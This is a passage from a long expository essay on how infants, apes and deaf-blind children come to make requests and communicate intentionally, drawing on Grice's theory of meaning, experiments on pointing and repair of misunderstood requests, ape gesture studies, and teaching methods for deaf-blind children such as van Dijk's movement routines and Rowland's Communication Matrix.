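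The researchers reasonably take these results to suggest that 11-month-olds communicate on purpose. The results are weaker evidence that infants make demands, since an infant who gives or shows her mother a toy is not asking her for one. In a play session, a child with toys on the floor and an attentive mother has little to ask for. Golinkoff's highchair lunches were better suited to studying demands.

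The second part of the research followed 58 of the infants. The team had filmed them again at 12 months and measured their vocabulary up to the age of two. The best predictor of a large vocabulary was how often an infant had looked at her mother while making sounds. An infant who did this one standard deviation more than average could be expected to say about 20 more words at 19 months. Grunts and squeals overall were associated with a smaller vocabulary, but those made while looking at the mother were associated with a larger one. This suggests that addressing someone was important, and that practice in making speech-like sounds does not fully explain the result.

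Mothers were more likely to say something relevant after a sound or gesture if the infant had looked at them. When the researchers took these replies into account, the best predictor of vocabulary became how often an infant made a sound while looking at the mother and got a relevant reply almost at once. In his doctoral thesis, Donnellan likewise found that replies often helped to explain the link between early signals and later words. He and his co-authors think it unlikely that the infants' sounds predicted vocabulary only because mothers replied to them, but they cannot rule it out. Since the researchers only observed how much infants looked at their mothers, it is also possible that sociable babies both look more and talk sooner.

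### Parents who answer before anyone has asked

Bates and her co-workers held that a child first intends to affect her mother and then finds ways of doing so. In a rival account, associated with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the mother treats a movement as a demand before the baby means it as one. Vygotsky described a baby trying to grasp something too far away, without addressing anybody. Her mother sees the outstretched hand, takes it as a request and brings the object. After this has happened many times, the baby begins to reach so that her mother will respond, and the failed grasp becomes a gesture.

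Raising the arms to be picked up may develop in a similar way. Volterra and colleagues explain that adults are usually higher up than the child, so she lifts her arms when they pick her up. After enough repetition, the adult can tell from the start of the movement what comes next, and in time the child makes it in order to be picked up. Volterra co-wrote the 1975 study, so the two accounts are evidently not complete opposites. She and her colleagues add that this kind of explanation is still highly debated for both human infants and apes.

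Early communication depends heavily on adults. Laakso and colleagues note that parents commonly take responsibility for getting themselves and the child interested in the same thing before she can do this herself. Adults also tend to say the relevant word just before or after a child's gesture. A mother may say "Up you come!" while lifting a child who has raised her arms. Volterra and colleagues suggest that this pairing of words with gestures is why infants' gestures were closely related to their understanding of words in a study of 492 Italian infants.

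It is less clear how a baby gets from learning that a movement works to meaning something by it. Learning from reward would make the reach more frequent without making it a request. A child cannot grasp a toy on the far side of the room by opening and closing her hand towards it, so if she does this only when somebody is watching, the obvious explanation is that she is doing it for that person to see. If she does it just as often when she is alone, it is probably a habit left over from grasping.

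The account also has trouble explaining new signals. Helen Keller mimed turning a key to Anne Sullivan, who had only just arrived at the house and can hardly have trained her to do it. Keller may well have learned from her family that people respond to gestures, but she then had to apply this to an unfamiliar bag and an unfamiliar person. Pointing is also a problem for Vygotsky. If infants point on their own before they reliably point for others, pointing may have begun as a way of attending to things rather than as a failed grasp.

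The rival account does not make wanting depend on language or even on adults. The baby in Vygotsky's example must want the object before her mother arrives, or there would be no reach to misread. Making a demand may not depend on language either, even though the mother who reads a request into the reach is a speaker. Researchers have seen infant bonobos and their mothers develop gestures that come before the mother carries the infant, much as human infants raise their arms before being picked up. If bonobos learn these gestures in the way the account supposes, the adult must respond consistently but does not need language.

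### What children do with the word "want"

Words replace gestures gradually. Before children put two words together, they combine gestures with words and with other gestures. Volterra and colleagues describe how a child may make an eating gesture and then point at a food to ask someone to feed it to her. English-speaking children start to say "want" at about two. They use it and other words for desire well before words for belief, such as "think", perhaps because saying what they want helps them get it.

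Harner and Khemlani, in *The development of desire language*, analysed 454 uses of "want" or "wanna" by children aged two to four, from a large collection of recorded conversations. In 85% of them, the children were talking about what they wanted. The two-year-olds wanted an object in 47% of their utterances and an action in 45%. For the four-year-olds, the figures were 21% and 65%. Children spoke of what their listener wanted only 8% of the time, usually in questions like "do you want medicine?"

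Harner and Khemlani suggest that when a two-year-old first says "want bottle", she may mean "give me bottle". She would then be using a word to do what she used to do by reaching, not reporting her own mind. An earlier study of Spanish-speaking children tried to separate such requests from other uses of *querer*, "to want". It counted 61% of uses as real references to somebody's wanting and 9% as mere requests, such as "want that doll". Some of the others were set phrases or repetitions of what an adult had just said. By this count, children were already referring to wanting, including other people's, by 23 months.

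Using "want" to request something is hard to separate from using it to express a desire, because a child who asks for a doll also reveals that she wants it. In one of Harner and Khemlani's recordings, a boy on a slide keeps saying "wanna jump". He may be asking permission, announcing what he is about to do, or telling the adult how he feels about jumping, and at his age there may be no fact about which of these he means. Other studies suggest that children do not clearly distinguish wanting to do something from intending to do it until about age five.

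Harner and Khemlani have the least evidence about children's first uses of "want". They left out utterances consisting only of "want", because these contained too little to analyse, and had only 19 usable examples from children under two. They conclude that two-year-olds mainly desire objects and come to desire actions more as they grow older. Their figures support this only for what children *say* they want, and even at two, children mentioned objects and actions almost equally often. The infants who pointed at a window to have someone open it already wanted an action, at an age when most children have only a handful of words, seldom including "want".

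## Whether infants mean to be understood, tested from 1997 to 2026

A two-year-old who says "want doll" may want only the doll, or she may also want her mother to understand that she is asking for it, as adults usually do when they ask for things. These aims are hard to tell apart because a mother who understands the request generally hands over the doll. In 1997 two psychologists found a way to separate them, and others have since tested whether younger infants and apes want to be understood.

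The question comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who tried in "Meaning" (1957) to say what it takes for someone to mean something by a gesture or utterance.

### Grice's analysis of a request

Grice gave the example of a man who wants to get rid of a greedy visitor. If the man throws a pound note out of the window, the visitor will run out after it without having been told to leave. If the man points at the door instead, he is relying on the visitor to see what he wants and to leave partly for that reason.

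Suppose a one-year-old holds out her hand towards a biscuit and fusses at her father. On Grice's analysis, she means that he should give it to her only if she intends:

1. that her father give her the biscuit;
2. that he recognise that she intends him to give it to her;
3. that he give it to her at least partly because he recognises this.

A child who fusses because the noise usually wears her father down satisfies only clause 1, as does the dinner guest with the empty wine glass. The child is treating her father somewhat as the man treats his greedy visitor, but she is still making a demand.

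Grice added clause 3 because an audience can recognise an intention without needing to recognise it in order to be convinced. If a man shows a husband a photograph of his wife embracing somebody else, the husband will believe the embrace happened whatever he thinks the man is trying to do. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took the man to be telling him something.

An audience can recognise that somebody is communicating and still misunderstand what they mean. Donnellan (2017), in *Intentional Communication in Infants and Toddlers*, gives the example of pointing at a kettle, which might be a request to switch it on, praise for it or a way of telling someone where it is.

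The analysis seems to require a lot of a one-year-old. Dan Sperber, who developed Grice's ideas, imagined Mary eating berries in front of Peter to tell him that they are edible. To understand her fully, Peter has to believe that Mary intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that the berries are edible. The child's request needs fewer layers, because she wants her father to do something and need not want him to believe anything about biscuits. But clause 2 still requires her to think about what her father thinks she intends. Most three-year-olds fail the Maxi test, which only requires them to work out what one boy believes about some chocolate. And if Davidson was right that the concept of belief requires language, a child without language could hardly satisfy clause 2.

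Other philosophers made the analysis even more demanding. In 1964 P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, described people who satisfy all three clauses without openly telling anyone anything. In a variation on the dinner guest example, the host watches in a mirror as the guest sets out his empty glass. The guest knows he is being watched, but the host does not realise that he knows. The guest can then intend the host to see what he wants and to fill the glass for that reason, while pretending not to ask. Strawson concluded that a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention in clause 2. Later writers constructed trickier cases that called for a fifth intention, and there was no obvious point at which to stop adding more.

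Grice later preferred to rule out hidden intentions of this kind, which avoids an endless series of clauses. Infants can also meet this requirement more easily, because a one-year-old who fusses openly for a biscuit is not hiding an intention, even if she has never thought of hiding one.

### Getting the object without being understood

Nobody can tell whether Jordan, the boy who rejected the milk at lunch, wanted his mother to understand him or only wanted the sponge, because she understood him at the moment she picked it up. Shwe and Markman (1997), in *Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals*, separated being understood from getting the object. Children aged 30 months asked an experimenter for something they wanted. She either understood or misunderstood the request, and the child either got the object or did not, which made four conditions.

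| | Child gets the object | Child does not get the object |
|---|---|---|
| Adult understands | No reason to say more | A reason to insist, if she wants the object |
| Adult misunderstands | A reason to correct the adult, but only if she wants to be understood | Both reasons |

To tell whether a child wants to be understood, we can look at what she does when an adult misunderstands her request but gives her what she asked for anyway. For example, a girl might ask her father for a biscuit and he might reply, "You want the cup? The cup's dirty, so have a biscuit." She has a reason to correct him only if she wanted him to understand her as well as give her the biscuit.

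The other cases are much less informative. A child whose father understands her and refuses may keep asking, hoping he will give in. If he misunderstands and gives her the cup, she may keep asking because she still has no biscuit. Neither reaction shows that she cares whether he understands her.

Shwe and Markman found that children clarified their requests more when the experimenter misunderstood them than when she understood, whether or not they got what they wanted. This is hard to explain as an attempt to get the object, since some of the children already had it.

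But other explanations are possible. A child who hears "cup" while looking at a biscuit may say "biscuit" because she likes naming things correctly, as children do with picture books. It would help to know how often children of this age correct an adult who misnames something nobody has asked for. The child may also worry that such a confused adult will take the biscuit away.

Most 30-month-olds already speak in short sentences, so these children's wish to be understood may have grown out of a year or more of conversation. In *Infants Communicate in Order to Be Understood*, Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010) gave a similar test to children aged 18, 24 and 30 months. Children of all three ages repaired requests that the adult had misunderstood, even when they had got the object anyway.

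At 18 months most children can say a few words, though many have not begun to combine them, so we can learn little from the result about children who have no conventional signs. It does suggest that a child can want others to understand her before she has much grammar, and more than two years before she is likely to pass the Maxi test. Either children can want to be understood without grasping false belief, or they grasp it long before they can show this by answering questions.

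Children of about this age also seem to understand something about other people's requests. In *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) had an adult make a request that could have referred to either an object right in front of her or one farther away. The infants tended to fetch the distant one, apparently because she could have picked up the near one herself.

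### What one-year-olds want when they point

Most children start to point at around their first birthday, when they have few words or none. Experiments on pointing therefore come closer to showing whether a child without language can mean to be understood. But psychologists have disagreed about whether infants of this age are trying to tell anyone anything.

Chris Moore and Barbara D'Entremont proposed in 2001 that 12-month-olds point because they want an adult to react to them emotionally. They had noticed that infants of this age often point at things the adult is already looking at, and rarely try to direct her attention to something new.

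*Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues, 2004) tested this idea with 75 infants. Each infant faced a white screen with curtained windows, where puppets, toys and coloured lights appeared out of reach. Whenever the infant pointed at one, an experimenter reacted for ten seconds in one of four ways, which stayed the same for each infant. With the first group, she looked back and forth between the infant and the object and talked excitedly about the object. With the second, she talked just as excitedly about the infant and never looked at the object. With the third, she looked at the object in silence, and with the fourth, she ignored everything and picked at her fingernails.

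Infants whose interest the experimenter shared pointed in more of the ten trials than infants who got any other reaction. They also pointed fewer times within each trial, presumably because one point got them what they wanted. Infants who got plenty of attention but no interest in the puppet were more likely to point again. This counts against Moore and D'Entremont's theory, which implies that such attention should have satisfied the infants.

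The researchers recruited only infants whose parents said they already pointed, and excluded another 26 who did not point during the session. The results therefore concern why infants point, not how many 12-month-olds do. A pilot study with 23 infants had produced much weaker results, which the researchers blamed mainly on showing each infant all four reactions.

A sceptic can still attribute the main result to learning. Over ten trials, an infant may discover that pointing leads to a lively conversation about a puppet, and point more because she enjoys it. But the sceptic then has to grant that she enjoys it more than an equally lively conversation about herself, which is quite close to what Liszkowski and colleagues claimed.

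Later experiments by the same group, which Liszkowski reviews in *Before L1*, tested whether infants also point for another person's benefit. An adult lost track of one of two boring objects and looked around for it with a puzzled expression. Twelve-month-olds pointed it out to her without showing any desire for it themselves, and did so more often when she did not know where it was than when she did. They also pointed less when an adult had turned sideways and could not see them.

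Other infants in these experiments pointed to things that were no longer there. They pointed to where an interesting event had happened after it ended, and when they wanted a missing object, they pointed to where it had usually been. A father could probably work out that his daughter wants a biscuit if she points at the empty plate, but he would have to know what had been on it.

*Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs of Their Communicative Partner* (Tauzin, Call and Gergely, 2024) reports a further sign that infants keep track of what other people know. The 18-month-olds in the study pointed at a hidden object more often when their partner did not know where it was. They also formed their points more carefully when this partner needed the extra information.

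Tomasello and colleagues defend what they call a rich interpretation, that a young infant who points for an adult is in some sense trying to influence the adult's mind. Morgenstern warns that scientists, like parents, may read too much into what infants do. This warning is fair for films of family life, but it applies less to these experiments, in which the adult followed a script and the infants behaved differently depending on what she could see or know.

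Caring what someone knows is different from wanting her to understand that one is telling her something. An infant might want her mother to see the puppet without wanting her to realise that anyone is drawing her attention to it. The experiments came closest to testing this when the adult looked at an irrelevant object near the puppet, and infants pointed at the puppet again. But the adult had both misunderstood the infant and failed to share the puppet with her, so infants might have pointed again for either reason. The equivalent of Shwe and Markman's revealing case would be an adult who misreads the point but happens to look at the puppet anyway.

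### A less demanding communicative intention

The philosopher Richard Moore thinks Grice's followers have made communication look harder than it is. As Donnellan explains Moore's view, the difficulty comes from placing one intention inside another, so Moore separates them. For example, Mary intends Peter to recognise that she is addressing him, and she also intends him to believe that the berries are edible. Neither intention is about the other, so Peter does not have to work through four nested layers to understand her.

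On this account, a one-year-old who asks her father for a biscuit must intend him to notice that she is addressing him and to pass her the biscuit. She can often make it clear that she is addressing him by calling or looking at him, and if they are already face to face, she may not have to do anything extra. Carlotta's behaviour in the corridor fits this account well, because she called her mother and then pointed at the sink. The dinner guest does not fit it, because he hopes the host will not notice that he is being addressed.

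The father then has to work out what the child wants, but he can do so without reasoning about what she intends him to believe. Liszkowski (2014), in *Two sources of meaning in infant communication*, suggests that infants and adults alike can use what has just happened and how the other person acts. If the biscuits have just gone back into the cupboard and the child is whining as she points at it, her father has a good idea of what she wants.

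One objection to Moore's account is that it may count too many acts as intentional communication. A child could call her father, make sure he is looking, and then scream until he gives her a biscuit to quiet her. She is addressing him and wants him to give her the biscuit, but, as with the greedy visitor, her plan doesn't depend on his understanding what she wants. Moore could require her to intend that her father act *because* he has worked out what she is addressing him about. But this would bring back Grice's clause 3 and some of the complexity that Moore hoped to avoid.

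Moore's account describes something weaker than the wish to be understood that Shwe and Markman tested. A child can address her father and want a biscuit from him without minding whether he understands her, as long as she gets it. If 12-month-olds turned out not to correct people who misunderstood them but gave them what they wanted anyway, they could still have communicative intentions in Moore's sense, though not in the sense of wanting their audience to recognise what they are trying to convey. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what counts as communication than about infants.

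In his thesis, Donnellan adopted the separated version and tested whether toddlers understand how the two intentions are related. A toddler who knows that a request works only if she notices it might pretend not to hear when her mother tells her to tidy up. Parents said that their children did this from 18 months, but Donnellan could not demonstrate it in experiments. He also tested whether toddlers can distinguish someone who ignores a request from someone who has not noticed it, and found no evidence that they can.

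These results are weak evidence that toddlers lack such understanding. Pretending not to hear takes self-control and a reason to deceive, and a toddler may notice that one adult is ignoring another but not react. But the remaining evidence that very young children have Grice's kind of understanding comes largely from how they correct misunderstandings, and the youngest children in those experiments were already learning to talk.

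### What apes ask for and what they tell

Apes are a useful comparison because they can make demands but are unlikely ever to learn a language. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist David Leavens and colleagues, captive chimpanzees gestured to a person about a banana they could not reach. They stopped when she gave them the whole banana, but usually kept gesturing and tried other signals when she gave them only half of it or some of their ordinary dry food.

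The chimpanzees were making demands, by the tests that psychologists apply to infants. They wanted something particular, since dry food did not satisfy them, and they directed their efforts at someone who could provide it. This is good evidence that a being can want something and ask for it without language. It does not show that the chimpanzees wanted the person to understand them, because whenever she seemed to have misunderstood, they also had no banana.

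Leavens and Tomasello agree that apes can ask for things but disagree about why apes seem to do so little else. Liszkowski and colleagues observe that apes raised by humans typically learn to point at what they want, but not to point at something to share their interest in it. Tomasello attributes this to a difference between species, since humans are unusually motivated to share experiences and to help others by informing them.

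Leavens attributes much of the difference to how infants and apes live. An infant in an experiment has usually spent a year among adults who point at things for her. A captive ape may have had little such experience, and researchers often test it through the bars of a cage. Wild apes hardly ever point, but a caged ape is in much the same position as a child in a highchair, with food out of reach and someone nearby who could fetch it. Leavens also complains that psychologists credit infants with understanding minds because of behaviour that they explain away in apes.

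Later evidence has weakened the case for at least one of the supposed differences between infants and apes. In an early comparison that Liszkowski describes, infants pointed to where a missing object was usually kept, but chimpanzees did not. But in 2015, Manuel Bohn, Josep Call and Tomasello himself reported that both great apes and 12-month-olds pointed at an empty plate to ask for more of the food it had held, though only when the food still in sight was worse.

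Attention may also explain why, for decades, chimpanzees did badly when a person tried to help them by pointing at hidden food. In Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, nine chimpanzees found the food when a person called them by name and made chimpanzee food calls while pointing, but not when she pointed without these sounds. The food calls may have made the chimpanzees keener to search, but could not by themselves have shown them where to look. If the result holds for other chimpanzees, earlier failures are poor evidence that chimpanzees cannot understand pointing meant to help them.

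The most disputed recent experiment, reported in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025), tested whether bonobos tell a partner what he doesn't know. Each bonobo watched as food was hidden under one of several cups. A human partner either saw this too or had his view blocked, and would give the bonobo the food if he could find it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when he had not seen where the food went. Only three bonobos took part, and Catherine Crockford, who studies communication in wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of them showed the effect. One of the three was Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with printed symbols, so the experiment did not cleanly test what an ape can do without conventional signs.

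Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a simpler explanation. During training, the partner always saw the food go in, and the bonobos received it whether they pointed or not. They may have learned that they did not need to point when he had a clear view. When a screen blocked his view, a bonobo that did nothing got the food only a third of the time, which gave it a reason to point. Tauzin adds that he and his colleagues tested apes and infants on unpractised tasks, and that both could adjust their points, but only the infants adjusted them more for someone who lacked information.

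Even if no such learning took place, Royka and Santos (2025) doubt that the results show how bonobos represent an ignorant partner. They ask whether a bonobo would expect him to search for the information he lacks, or would be surprised if he found a reward on his first try among 50 possible places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) describe the issue as whether apes can represent ignorance or only states more like knowledge. A bonobo that can represent only knowledge-like states might never think of its partner as ignorant, but still point whenever it had not seen him find out where the food was.

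Whichever explanation is right, the bonobos pointed to get food. Their points may have been informative, but they were also demands, whereas an infant who points to help an adult find a boring object is not asking for anything. Some evidence suggests that apes inform one another without getting food for it. Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a snake when others in the group do not know it is there. *Growing Communicators* (2026) refers to a lack of evidence that animals ask their own kind for information or pass knowledge on. The alarm calls are at least some evidence that chimpanzees pass knowledge on, although they could also come from a simpler tendency to call until everyone has reacted.

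### A language without communicative intentions

A chimpanzee may be able to ask for a banana without any language. In *Language without communication intention*, Strawson (2018) argues that a language can also exist without its speakers meaning to tell each other things. He wrote the paper in 1981, well before he imagined the weather watchers.

He imagines a community of beings he calls the As. They seem to think in English sentences, as people sometimes do, and now and then a sentence comes out aloud. They cannot control this and never intend to tell anybody anything. Other As who hear the sounds cannot help taking them as words, and understand them as the speaker does. The As always believe what they involuntarily say, so these outbursts are often useful. If one of them thinks there is a lion by the river and says so, the others stay away.

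Strawson points out that people understand speech in much the same involuntary way. A Frenchman listening to the news in French cannot choose to hear it as mere noise, the way an Englishman who knows no French hears it. To show that such understanding does not depend on any idea of communication, Strawson imagines a man with brain damage who no longer grasps that people ever mean to tell each other things, but who can still read a science textbook and learn from it. Strawson also suggests that when young children say things like "Ball gone" with obvious satisfaction, they may simply enjoy making sounds that fit what has happened.

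The textbook example is persuasive about understanding a language that already exists, but less so about whether a community could have one from the start. The man's English came from people who meant to tell each other things, and so did the English that Strawson gives the As. Strawson recognises that the As have a language only if there is a right and a wrong about what their sounds mean. Suppose one of them begins to hear "There is a lion" as meaning that the river is low. We could say that the others understand the words correctly because that is how the community takes them, but then a shared habit of interpretation determines what the words mean, where Grice thought speakers' intentions did. Strawson would be happy with that, since he thinks that such habits are what meaning requires.

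If one of the As thinks "I want some water" and the words come out, the others learn exactly what it wants and may bring some. But it has not asked for water, just as a newborn does not ask for milk by crying. Its words are a signal rather than a demand, even though they are as precise as an adult's request.

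## Teaching children born deaf-blind to make demands, 1960s to 2026

Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman could see and hear before they fell ill. A child who is deaf-blind from birth has never seen anyone point or heard anyone ask for anything. If she gets an adult to rock her or open a box, she can't be drawing on a language she began to learn and then lost. Marie Heurtin was deaf-blind from birth, but the account of her comes from one admiring professor. Rubella epidemics in the 1960s left many more children with impaired sight and hearing, and teachers have since worked with them and increasingly filmed the lessons.

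These children are a better test than Keller, though an imperfect one. In *Promoting bodily-tactile interactions between mothers and their young children with visual impairment*, Peltokorpi (2025) notes that many of them keep some sight or hearing and that most have other disabilities. One study she cites found cognitive impairment in 87.5% of people with congenital deaf-blindness. She warns that ordinary tests are poorly suited to them, and that a delay may come from the deaf-blindness itself. If such a child never makes a demand, the reason could be her lack of language, a brain injury, or years of getting no response. A clear demand from one child is therefore much more informative than the absence of demands in another.

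### Signals by touch

Tests for sighted infants depend too heavily on gaze to work for deaf-blind children. Adults miss signals even from blind infants who hear well. Peltokorpi describes Gunilla Preisler's observations of blind infants aged ten or eleven months, who turned towards an interesting sound or went stiff. Their parents easily mistook this for lack of interest. Selma Fraiberg found that a blind infant might touch an adult after a game to ask for more. Most of the mothers did not recognise such gestures, and the professionals took a long time to learn them.

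Deaf-blind children and their teachers can miss each other's attempts to communicate. Vervloed and colleagues filmed a three-year-old boy with his teacher in 2006 and found that each missed over half of the other's attempts to make contact. Prolonged exchanges filled less than 2% of the recordings. Susan Bruce studied the teachers of three deaf-blind children and found that they were responsive but often replied only in speech. Two of the children could not perceive speech, so these replies could not show them that anyone had noticed them.

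Touch can do much of what looking does for a sighted child. A deaf-blind girl who wants a box opened might put her hand on her teacher's arm, hold still for a moment, and then place his hand on the lid. These correspond roughly to looking at him, waiting and pointing. But she may be holding his arm for balance, and she may be pausing to work out what she is touching. She may also be using his hand as a tool, and probably is if she presses his fingers under the lid and tries to lever it up with them. If she lets go and waits, she is leaving him to open the box.

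Some signals are not addressed to anyone at first. Peltokorpi retells the case of Fredrik, a five-year-old deaf-blind boy who hated having his teeth brushed. When he expected it, he drew his fists down his cheeks. His carers began to imitate the movement, and when he cried, his teacher made the ordinary sign for crying on Fredrik's cheeks. The two gestures developed into a new one. Later, when he was crying, Fredrik took a carer's hand, put it on his cheek and helped the carer make the sign. His first gesture showed that he disliked the toothbrush, but it didn't depend on anyone being there. With the later one he was telling somebody how he felt, and perhaps asking for comfort.

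### Moving together, then stopping

Jan van Dijk, who worked with deaf-blind children at Sint-Michielsgestel in the Netherlands, developed the best-known method of drawing out such signals and wrote about it from 1965. He began with movement, because even a child who seems to communicate nothing usually moves. If a boy rocks, the adult sits against him and rocks to his rhythm. They then repeat a short sequence, such as rocking, clapping and lying back, until the boy begins to lean or tense before the next part. The adult then stops at a familiar point and waits. The adult treats whatever the boy does to restart the sequence as a request, and they carry on.

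As the child progresses, he and the adult move side by side without touching, and he copies movements after the adult has finished them. Objects and gestures from an activity come to stand for it, so a spoon can signal lunch. The method is also used in assessment, and the Nordic Welfare Centre's *Revealing Hidden Potentials* (2020) includes a chapter on using van Dijk's strategies to analyse how people learn.

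The routine matters because it leads the child to expect more rocking, which gives her a reason to act when it stops. The wait matters too, and the Scottish Sensory Centre advises adults to allow more time than would feel natural in a spoken conversation. Van Dijk's generous reading of the child's movements is good teaching, for much the reason Vygotsky gave, that a child may learn to ask by being answered. But an adult who restarts the game after any movement cannot tell whether the child meant it as a request.

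Suppose a girl and her teacher have rocked together every morning for weeks, with her sitting on the floor between his legs and leaning back against his chest. One morning he stops, and she kicks, squeals and pushes back against him.

The child may kick and squeal because she is still excited from the rocking game. The teacher can check whether she also does this during the rocking. If she does, the kicks are evidence of little more than enjoyment. If she kicks only after he stops, she might still just be frustrated. Pushing back looks like better evidence of a demand, and the Scottish Sensory Centre describes a game in which the child does this to rock again. But she might simply be trying to rock by herself.

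For the push to count as a demand, she must make it in order to get him to rock her. There would be good evidence of this if she:

- pushes when she can feel him behind her, and seldom when she sits alone;
- pushes once or twice and then pauses against him, so that he can start;
- pushes harder, or pulls at his arms, if he does nothing;
- settles when the rocking resumes, but not when he does something else.

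The last of these is easy to test. *Handbook* (Rowland, 2013) suggests that when a child seems to be asking for rocking, the adult should start singing to her instead and see whether she is surprised or frustrated. With a deaf-blind girl, the teacher would have to use something she can feel, such as stroking her arm. If she relaxes, she may only have wanted contact. If she shakes the teacher off and pushes back again, she probably wanted to rock.

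She may well have learned to push because pushing has led to rocking before, but the push can still be a demand. She could also pass all four checks without having a communicative intention.

If the child does nothing when the adult stops an activity, he learns very little, because she may not have noticed or may have had enough. The Scottish Sensory Centre tells adults to regard "no" as just as successful a communication as "yes". This is sensible, because a child whose refusals never work has little reason to expect that her requests will.

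### Rowland's seven levels

Charity Rowland, a researcher in Oregon, first published the Communication Matrix in 1990. Parents and teachers use it to record how someone with severe disabilities communicates. The Communication Matrix (2018) covers 24 messages, grouped under four reasons for communicating: refusing things, obtaining things, interacting socially and exchanging information. It also has seven levels, which the rocking game can illustrate.

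| Level | What belongs there | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Pre-intentional behaviour | Behaviour outside the child's control that reflects how she feels | She stiffens when she is uncomfortable |
| II. Intentional behaviour | Behaviour she controls but does not use to communicate | She rocks by herself when the teacher stops |
| III. Unconventional communication | Body movements, sounds or simple gestures meant for someone | She pushes against the teacher and waits |
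| IV. Conventional communication | Gestures that adults also use, such as nodding or pointing | She nods when he gives a small trial rock |
| V. Concrete symbols | Objects, pictures or gestures that resemble what they stand for | She hands him a piece of the mat they sit on |
| VI. Abstract symbols | Single words or signs | She makes the sign for "rock" |
| VII. Language | Two or three symbols combined by grammatical rules | She signs "rock fast" |

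In a handout, the Rural Institute summarises the first three levels as states, functions and intents. At Level II, a carer can see that a child's rocking serves to continue a pleasure. At Level III, the child uses her behaviour to request it. Demands therefore begin at Level III and language at Level VII, so a child at Levels III to VI could make demands without having a language. Because this is a classification, somebody still has to show that a particular child belongs at one of those levels.

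Many deaf-blind children stay below Level VII for years. Peltokorpi cites a study of 71 deaf-blind children aged 3 to 18, of whom 41% had only preverbal communication and 18% had language appropriate for their age. She suspects even these figures are too favourable, because the sample may have included children with Usher syndrome, who generally lose their sight later and have better language.

Rowland acknowledges that many Level IV gestures, especially pointing, need good sight. A deaf-blind child who never points may still make demands at Level III and go on to use objects as symbols, so the absence of Level IV gestures from her record does not necessarily mean she understands less.

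The more serious difficulty is that the people who complete the Matrix have usually already decided what the child's movements mean. Rowland warns them that they can err in either direction, and encourages parents and professionals to assess the same child and compare their answers. This will expose some mistakes, but if a girl's mother and teacher have both learned to treat a kick as "more", they will agree whether or not they are right. A better check is to deliberately give the child the wrong thing.

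### What changed when adults changed

In the 2000s, van Dijk and his Dutch colleague Marleen Janssen turned from teaching the child to coaching the adults around her. *Applying the Diagnostic Intervention Model for Fostering Harmonious Interactions* (Janssen et al., 2006) gives the central role to an interaction coach who supervises the child's educators. *Harmonious Interactions*, from the National Center on Deaf-Blindness, describes video analysis as an essential part of the training. The video lets adults see signals they missed at the time.

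In 2003, Janssen, Marianne Riksen-Walraven and van Dijk tested their programme with six deaf-blind children, comparing each child's behaviour before and after the educators' training. In all six, the behaviours they hoped to encourage became more frequent and those they hoped to reduce became rarer. Saskia Damen, Janssen and others later taught people to respond in ways their partner could feel, for example by lightly tapping a man's cheek when he smiled. Peltokorpi reports that this and other strategies made the exchanges more reciprocal.

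Nancy Brady and Susan Bashinski's 2008 study bears more directly on demands. They worked with nine children who had both vision and hearing loss, setting up situations that gave each child a reason to communicate and building on the gestures and sounds the child already made. All nine began to initiate intentional communication more often. The pilot study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come with age or familiarity.

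An older study shows how specific a demand from a play routine can be. In 1982, Sally Rogow followed ten children aged 15 months to seven years who had visual impairments and other disabilities. She and the adults around the children taught them social games, and the children came to use gestures and body positions to indicate which game they wanted. One stretched out her arms for London Bridge. General excitement cannot explain a gesture used for a particular game. These children could hear, however, so they may have learned partly from the songs.

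Peltokorpi worked with a deaf-blind girl called Emma, aged three years and ten months, who could see little more than light and stripes. After two sessions of ordinary play, Peltokorpi guided the parents through eight more over about six weeks. Emma's mother learned to imitate her movements and sounds in ways that Emma could feel. Their imitative exchanges grew longer, and Emma responded more often by smiling and by putting her hands on her mother's face. Because of an ear infection, Emma wore her hearing aids in only the last guided session, so better hearing is unlikely to explain these changes.

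One child filmed for six weeks cannot show much about children in general, and smiling is not the same as making a demand. Emma's parents reported that, before the guidance, she raised her hand when she wanted a physical game to continue and made a sign for "drink" in the air. If they read her correctly, she already wanted particular things and had ways of showing it. The guidance gave her a partner whose replies she could perceive.

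In studies of this kind, it is hard to tell a change in the child from a change in the adults. A mother who has learned what to look for will report more signals even if her daughter does nothing new. Researchers can avoid this by having someone count the signals on film without knowing which sessions came after the training. If the number still rises, the child may be signalling more because adults have begun to respond. That would be a change in her behaviour, but not necessarily in what she wants.

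### DeafBlind adults as teachers

Nearly all of this work came from people who can see and hear. *Becoming Protactile* (Lu, Nuccio and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception. Protactile is a touch-based language that has emerged among DeafBlind adults in the United States, many of whom capitalize "DeafBlind" to mark a community. Jelica Nuccio, a DeafBlind educator, visited two deaf-blind three-year-olds, called Jad and Ana in the study, every week for four months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither child had encountered Protactile before.

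Nuccio first had to get within reach of the children. Jad's teachers usually sat on the sofa while he stayed in his chair at a distance. Ana and Nuccio tended to drift towards the walls and furniture, which helped them tell where they were, and Ana's family kept bringing her back to the empty middle of the room because they thought she was safer there. Her parents had good reason to worry, since she sometimes threw herself about, but a deaf-blind child on an empty floor can find very little to want or to draw anyone's attention to.

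Jad liked to rock when he was happy. Nuccio saw that his rocking might be communicative or might be a way of soothing himself, and she left the question open. Lu and colleagues write that she *proposed* intentions to the children more than she attributed intentions to them, and then looked for evidence in what they did next. A teacher who stops a rocking game and tries out different replies does something similar.

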